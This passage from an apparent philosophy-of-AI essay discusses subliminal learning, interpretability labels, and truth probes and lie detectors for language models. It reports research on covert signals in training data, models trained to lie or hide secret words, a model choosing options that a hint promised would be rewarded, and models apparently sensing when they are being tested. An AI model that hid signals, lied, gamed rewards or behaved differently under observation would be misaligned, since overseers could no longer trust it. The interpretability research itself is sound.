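| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
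|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is much stronger between copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the student learns an internal direction like the one the instruction produces in the teacher, and the parts of that direction that help predict the numbers are mostly specific to one model.

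Tang and colleagues also looked for what in the lists carried the preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with randomly drawn ones, keeping how often each number occurred but removing any connection to the prompt or to the other numbers. These lists retained 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Some of the preference was therefore carried by how often each number occurred, though a reader couldn't learn anything about owls from seeing that 437 was unusually common.

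### An artifact of training?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose "rank" limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that the effect peaked at certain ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

The effect also depended on the prompt. In one case, a student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, with an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. When asked for its favorite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same instruction, but in only 0.9% with an instruction that called it Qwen.

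Feng and colleagues dispute that LoRA is the cause. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that the effect fell steadily as rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a student with the lowest rank named the cat 87% of the time, and one with all its weights trained named it 3% of the time. But other ways of restricting how a student could change also strengthened the effect, and with enough different lists it appeared even when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect when training all the weights. The effect looks real, but its size depends heavily on how the student learns and on the prompt it receives afterward.

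### Influence without meaning

A person who reads the list learns nothing about owls, but a student model trained on it comes to favor them if it shares the teacher's starting weights. A different model may hardly change. What a text conveys seems to depend on the system that takes it in, as well as on the text and its author.

One could reply that the list influences the student without meaning anything about owls, just as coffee can make a reader more alert without telling them anything. The list can't be wrong about owls, and if the student came to favor wolves instead, it wouldn't have misunderstood the numbers. By the standards for representation discussed earlier, the list carries information about the teacher's preference but has no evident function of doing so.

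Defenders of meaning can point out that the influence is unusually specific. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favorite, such as cities in the same region. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) connected a student to an image generator, which then drew the student's animal more often than when it was connected to the original model. A habit of writing "owl" wouldn't explain either result.

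These findings are better evidence of content in the student than in the list. They suggest that training changed states that were already related to the student's other states about animals or cities, and those states might have content. The list could cause this change without having that content itself.

Nief and colleagues warn that attackers might use such lists deliberately to hide signals in training data. A list chosen to make a student model prefer owls would be closer to a coded instruction, because someone would have sent it with an aim and the model would respond as the sender expected. The numbers and their effect on the student could be the same as in the accidental case, so if only the deliberate list means something, the difference must come from its history and purpose.

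The reply still leaves a problem for anyone who judges training data by reading it, because a student model can learn a preference for owls from the lists even after software has removed every mention of owls.

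## What follows when a researcher labels an internal state with a concept?

To find out what the student model was learning, researchers would have had to look for the change in its activations, because searching the training data for owls would not have revealed it. Activations are unlabeled, so if researchers found a pattern there and called it "owl", they would be making a claim about what the pattern represents. How good that claim is depends on how they arrived at the name and on what gives an internal state its content.

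### Where the names come from

A researcher chooses the concept before training a probe, because someone has to label the training examples "Cairo" or "not Cairo". The probe can therefore detect only concepts that someone has thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite order. It is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

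h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, each d is a direction called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and having many active features, so nearly every f is 0. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It had 34 million features, but only about 100 were active at a time. One responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

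After a feature is found, a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and writes a short label. A second model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the label's score measures how accurate those predictions are. Suppose one feature's top passages mention Tahrir Square, the Egyptian Museum and flights to Cairo. The label "Cairo" would probably score well, but "Egypt" might score nearly as well. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that such a score can't show whether a label describes what the feature does or something that merely correlates with it.

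A label can also name a behavioral tendency rather than content. Chalmers discusses a feature called "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters the user. People can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so the feature may mark the model's tendency to flatter without representing flattery as a topic.

The newest systems put activations into words directly. Some answer a researcher's questions about an activation, and others describe it without a specific question.

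### How reliable is a named feature?

A feature with a good label can still fail to respond to much of what the label covers. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), Tian, Tian and Hu tested this on an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a small Google model. For each feature, they had a language model write ten new passages resembling those that activated it, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth.

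The failures don't seem to be due to flaws in the new passages. Human judges who didn't know each passage's source rated 79% of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that were real examples. The true failure rate may be higher, because Tian and colleagues had already removed features that were rare or that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, leaving only 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled.

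If the "Cairo" feature is active, the passage is probably about Cairo, but the model may still be processing the city in some other way when the feature is inactive. One known cause is that a general feature, such as "math", can be inactive when a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. Similarly, an "Egyptian cities" feature might be inactive for Cairo because the "Cairo" feature is active.

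### Putting activations into words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. They tested these oracles on 20 models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed a hidden instruction, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Simple prompting tricks, which don't use the model's activations, did better on one of the three kinds of secret tested.

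An oracle could also answer without learning anything about the model's processing. Activations contain much information about the text that produced them, so the oracle might reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason such systems are hard to evaluate. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on one group of tests, a model given only the text did at least as well as the methods that read activations. Secret words are a better test because they don't appear in the text.

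A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close. As Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody can check directly whether a description is accurate, so reconstruction serves as the standard. The measure is

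fraction of variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are average squared distances. If guessing the average gave an error of 10 and the reconstruction an error of 3, the fraction would be 0.7. The systems for three Claude models reached fractions of 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. But the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a detail more if it recurs at several tokens.

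Later work found the same weakness and some ways to reduce it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims increased as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that results on all their tests improved early in training, but that long training could make some worse. Their extensions to the method reduced false claims and let it use activations from several layers and positions. A verbalizer can also work on a changed copy of its model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), verbalizers read activations from twelve models, each trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", and named the concealed word at 14% to 27% of positions.

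### Finding a state without explaining it

Reconstruction can improve without the description becoming more accurate, because the reconstructor only needs enough information to find the right activation. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts. One part lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and the other interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The first part might be enough to locate the activation. If so, deleting the second part would not make the reconstruction worse, and replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose would affect the reconstruction only through the change in wording.

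Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. Among false claims, losing one that was close to the topic hurt more than losing an unrelated one. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) focuses on false claims like these, whose wording helps the reconstructor. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the descriptions are right about what the model is doing.

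Intervening on the internal state is a harder test of the label. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and replaced an internal feature labeled "Texas" with one for California. The model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had been the wrong label, the swap would probably have produced something else. Researchers can test descriptions in a similar way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's activation before it rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, and converted the difference between the two versions into a change to the activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

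### What a researcher claims with the label "Cairo"

In *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) distinguish assigning an interpretation to a vector from explaining what makes the vector stand for anything. A researcher who labels a feature "Cairo" has assigned an interpretation. To find out whether the label is correct, the researcher also needs a view about what makes the feature stand for anything.

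Suppose the feature is active on passages about Cairo, Egypt, and sometimes on passages about Cairo, Illinois, and that amplifying it makes the model mention the Nile. Whether this evidence supports the label depends on which theory of content one accepts.

If content is inherited, the label is a claim about history. The feature exists because people wrote about Cairo, and their uses of the name lead back to the Egyptian city. On Cappelen and Dever's version, the feature's content depends on where most of the information behind it came from. A researcher could refute the label by tracing that information to the town in Illinois, but not by experimenting on the activations alone, because a model with identical weights trained on English* would pass the same experiments. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would add that the right history doesn't make a vector represent anything.

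If content is conceptual role, the "Cairo" feature has to lead to the conclusions that follow from a city's being Cairo. Swapping it for a "Baghdad" feature should change the country to Iraq, the river to the Tigris and the currency to the dinar. But real interventions often change only part of a role. Chalmers discusses a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". It also handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, so a feature that responds to "Cairo" might not respond to "Le Caire".

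If content comes from selection, labeling a feature "Cairo" implies that training kept it because it carried information about the city. Training might instead have kept it because it helped the model predict the word "Cairo", whatever the facts about the city. Researchers could compare copies of the model saved during training to see which predictions improved as the feature developed, which could help decide between these explanations. If content comes from structure, the label is correct only if the feature's relations to the features for Alexandria and Baghdad match the relations among the cities, and the model uses that match.

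Interpretationism is the view closest to how researchers score labels in practice. On this view, "Cairo" is right if it helps people predict the model better than any rival label does. If "Cairo" and "the Egyptian capital" help equally with prediction, neither is more correct. But interpretationism is a theory about whole systems, and a single feature may not do enough for anyone to interpret it on its own.

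| Source of content | Claim behind the label "Cairo" | Evidence that would refute it | If the feature is also active for Cairo, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited reference | The feature comes from uses of the name that lead back to the Egyptian city | Most of the information behind it came from uses of the name for something else | The label survives if Egypt is still the main source |
| Conceptual role | The feature leads to conclusions about Egypt, the Nile and so on | Swapping it changes one answer and leaves the related ones alone | It depends on whether the model goes on to infer Egypt or Illinois |
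| Selected function | Training kept the feature because it carried information about the city | It developed because it helped predict the word, whatever the facts | This is an error by the model, if its function is to track the Egyptian city |
| Structure | Its relations to other features match relations among cities, and the model uses the match | Changing those relations doesn't affect answers, or success depends on a match with word use instead | This is an error if the model then gets the town's location wrong |
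| Interpreter | The label predicts the model's behavior better than its rivals do | A label such as "Egypt" predicts it better | This is a point in favor of the rival label "places called Cairo" |

The same finding can therefore show either that the researcher mislabeled the state or that the model made a mistake, depending on the theory of content. A researcher who reports a "Cairo feature" without a theory of content leaves open which conclusion to draw.

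### "Cairo is not in Egypt"

Belief is harder to label than a city. To show that a model believes Cairo is in Egypt, a researcher has to find a state that registers whether a whole sentence is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, by the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, sets four conditions for such a state, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

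- **Accuracy:** What the researcher reads from the state should be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers. If true beliefs don't help explain the model's success, there is little reason to attribute beliefs to it.
- **Coherence:** The readings should fit together. If "Cairo is in Egypt" gets 0.9, "Cairo is not in Egypt" should get about 0.1, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change its reading. The method should also work on combinations, such as two sentences joined by "and".
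- **Uniformity:** The same state, read in the same way, should work for cities, numbers and job applicants.
- **Use:** The model should use the difference between true and false when it decides what to write.

Researchers judged early truth probes by accuracy alone. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes classified new sentences of this kind well. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. This may be because the probes had learned to detect whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "Cairo" and "Egypt" do even in the false sentence "Cairo is not in Egypt".

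Consistency isn't enough to show that a state represents truth either. In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a state whose readings for a sentence and its negation were consistent, without using labels for which sentences were true. Herrmann and Levinstein found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences. They argue that too many properties other than truth are consistent. For example, what most Westerners believe is nearly as consistent as what is true, so a method that looks only for consistency could find either.

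### Repairs

Newer probes do much better on plain statements. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained truth probes on raw text and applied them to statements in a chat format. Given a random true statement and a random false one, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B scores the true one higher 92% of the time, and the probe for Qwen 3 8B does so 99% of the time. The paper warns that the probes may still track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. It also found a direction that separated statements people believed in a past era from statements that were false even by that era's standards. This direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so the model seems to represent what a character would endorse separately from what is true.

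Role-play is a problem for these methods because a model can write falsehoods in character while having the correct information. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, the researchers asked each question five times and dropped any question where the assistant disagreed with the facts. They then tested whether eight earlier probes could recover the default belief while the model played a character who denied it. They also propose a new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with the model's instructions, which could keep it from tracking obedience instead of truth.

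Dropping questions the model answers wrongly makes the test cleaner, but it leaves out false beliefs, which a belief detector should also find. If a model sincerely answered that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the question would not be in the test. A probe that passes might therefore be detecting whether a statement is true rather than whether the model believes it, and the difference would show only when the model was wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein also accept leaving out wrong answers as a starting point.

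Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to find models whose lies contradict their own beliefs. They show that many models trained to lie can't be verified to believe the opposite of what they say, so earlier successes and failures at detecting their lies are hard to interpret. They then compared four lie detectors on 31 models of very different sizes. When a prompt told the model to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On models trained to lie, the two activation probes and a detector based on the probabilities of the model's words did much worse. Only a judge that read the model's written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 0.82 across lies and honest answers, where guessing would give 0.5.

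That last result is partly circular. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their way of verifying beliefs favored ones that show up in written reasoning, and the judge reads that same reasoning. Testing a belief detector requires some other way of knowing what the model believes, and so far researchers have usually relied on something the model has written. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

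### Having a map and believing it

A state could meet the first three of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still not be a belief. An atlas represents Cairo as being in Egypt but doesn't believe it. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the difference is that a belief disposes its holder to act. For example, someone who believes that Cairo is in Egypt and wants to see it will buy a ticket to Egypt.

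Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have representations. They take one condition from each of five approaches to representation: internal states should carry information, cause behavior, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. They find evidence that models meet each condition in interpretability research, including the Othello experiments. Some of that evidence is weaker than they suggest, because it often doesn't show whether a state tracks the world or what people write about it.

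Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief. A model may recommend a flight to Egypt in one conversation and treat Cairo as a town in Illinois in the next, depending on the prompt. If its outputs vary too much, no set of goals and beliefs explains them well. Models' behavior in games suggests planning that beliefs and desires would explain, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive. Requiring that stable goals and beliefs explain a model's outputs is stronger than Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, because a truth-tracking state could affect the next word every time without serving any stable goal.

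### From concepts to whole thoughts

Even a complete list of active concepts would leave out much of what a model represents. Chalmers points out that if the features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The list also leaves out how the concepts combine. If "Greg", "Amira", "Italy" and "Egypt" are all active, it doesn't show who lives where.

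Labeling an internal state with a concept does not identify a proposition, which is what a whole sentence expresses and what can be true or false. Even knowing the proposition would not be enough to tell what the model will do next, because a model can take different attitudes toward it. It could predict that Cairo will flood, try to prevent the flood, or assume that Cairo will flood in order to work out an evacuation plan. Chalmers calls the attempt to find such attitudes propositional interpretability. He defines these attitudes loosely enough that a thermostat could have a goal, so the project doesn't depend on whether models have minds.

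His proposed aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. While a model helped someone book a trip, the log might contain entries like these:

- Judgment, probability 0.9: the user means Cairo in Egypt.
- Goal: find a flight that arrives before Friday.
- Supposition: the user has no visa.

No current method can produce such a log. Probing needs a separate classifier for each proposition, so it can't discover one that nobody expected. Probes also have to be trained on examples where researchers already know the truth, and researchers rarely know a model's goals in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected features, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues took a first step toward combining concepts into propositions. They used one probe to find names in a short text, another to find countries,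 and a third to match each name with its country, which let them produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Their method works only for kinds of facts that the researchers chose beforehand.

A log also could not record every attitude. Anyone who believes that Cairo is in Egypt arguably also believes that either Cairo is in Egypt or the moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many similar claims. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at a given moment, or only those that match a search.

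Descriptions from natural language autoencoders look more like a thought log because they are written in sentences, but it is hard to check which attitude they describe. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to name an odd number, but a hint in its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always chose an even number. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and changed the activation to match, the model chose odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain output, because either would respond to the edit in the same way.

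The same difficulty arises when researchers use the descriptions to check whether Claude thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the descriptions suggested this. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those Claude never mentioned a test. The rate fell when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but it might only track whether a prompt looks artificial. To support the label "believes it is being tested", researchers could check whether the state also affects what the model does. For example, they could keep the artificial style but make clear in the prompt that the consequences are real, and see whether the model behaves more cautiously.

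Chalmers also recognizes that a log may need information from outside the model. If what "water" refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings, activations alone can't determine what a thought about water is about. He suggests that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" would often be good enough. This helps on Twin Earth, where only the liquid is different, but it wouldn't help with a model trained on English*, where "clear" and "liquid" would have different meanings too.

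### Categories without a word

All these methods end by assigning a human word or sentence, which is a mistake if models track features that match no human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously because models learn so differently from people. Chalmers allows for propositions that neither our language nor the model's can express, which a log could record only in some new notation.

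Unnamed features are easy to find. Just under half of the 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable when Claude itself interpreted them. But most of the rest may still represent concepts that people can understand. Tian and colleagues examined features that responded reliably to similar passages but had low interpretability scores. They found that the low scores were mainly due to the automatic scoring, and that the features made sense once a person looked at them.

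Other features that nobody can name may be products of the method. One feature often splits into several narrower ones when researchers use a larger autoencoder, so an unnamed feature might be a piece of something familiar, cut in an awkward place. Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, since biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the real one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists instability among the known problems of sparse autoencoders, because retraining one from a different random start can produce different features.

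The part of an activation that descriptions fail to capture is also hard to interpret. If a natural language autoencoder explains 70% of the variance, the other 30% could be content that can't be put into words, content that a better verbalizer would have put into words, or noise.

A good candidate for a non-human category must reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder or change its size, and changing the category's activation must affect the model's output consistently. Researchers could then give some people the best available description of the category and others examples, and ask both groups to predict which new passages would activate it. If the group with examples did much better, they would have learned a category they had no word for, and they could invent one. If both groups failed but another model could learn the category from examples, the category might be hard for people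 to grasp.

Showing that a state responds to something regular does not explain how the state could be wrong, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think a theory of content for neural networks must also do. Familiar labels make this look easier than it is. When a feature labeled "Cairo" is active on a passage about Illinois, we can at least suspect a mistake, because we know what "Cairo" usually means. But suppose an unnamed feature is active for Cairo, Lima and a recipe for onion soup. Without knowing what the feature is for, we couldn't tell whether its response to the recipe was a mistake or the recipe belonged in the category.
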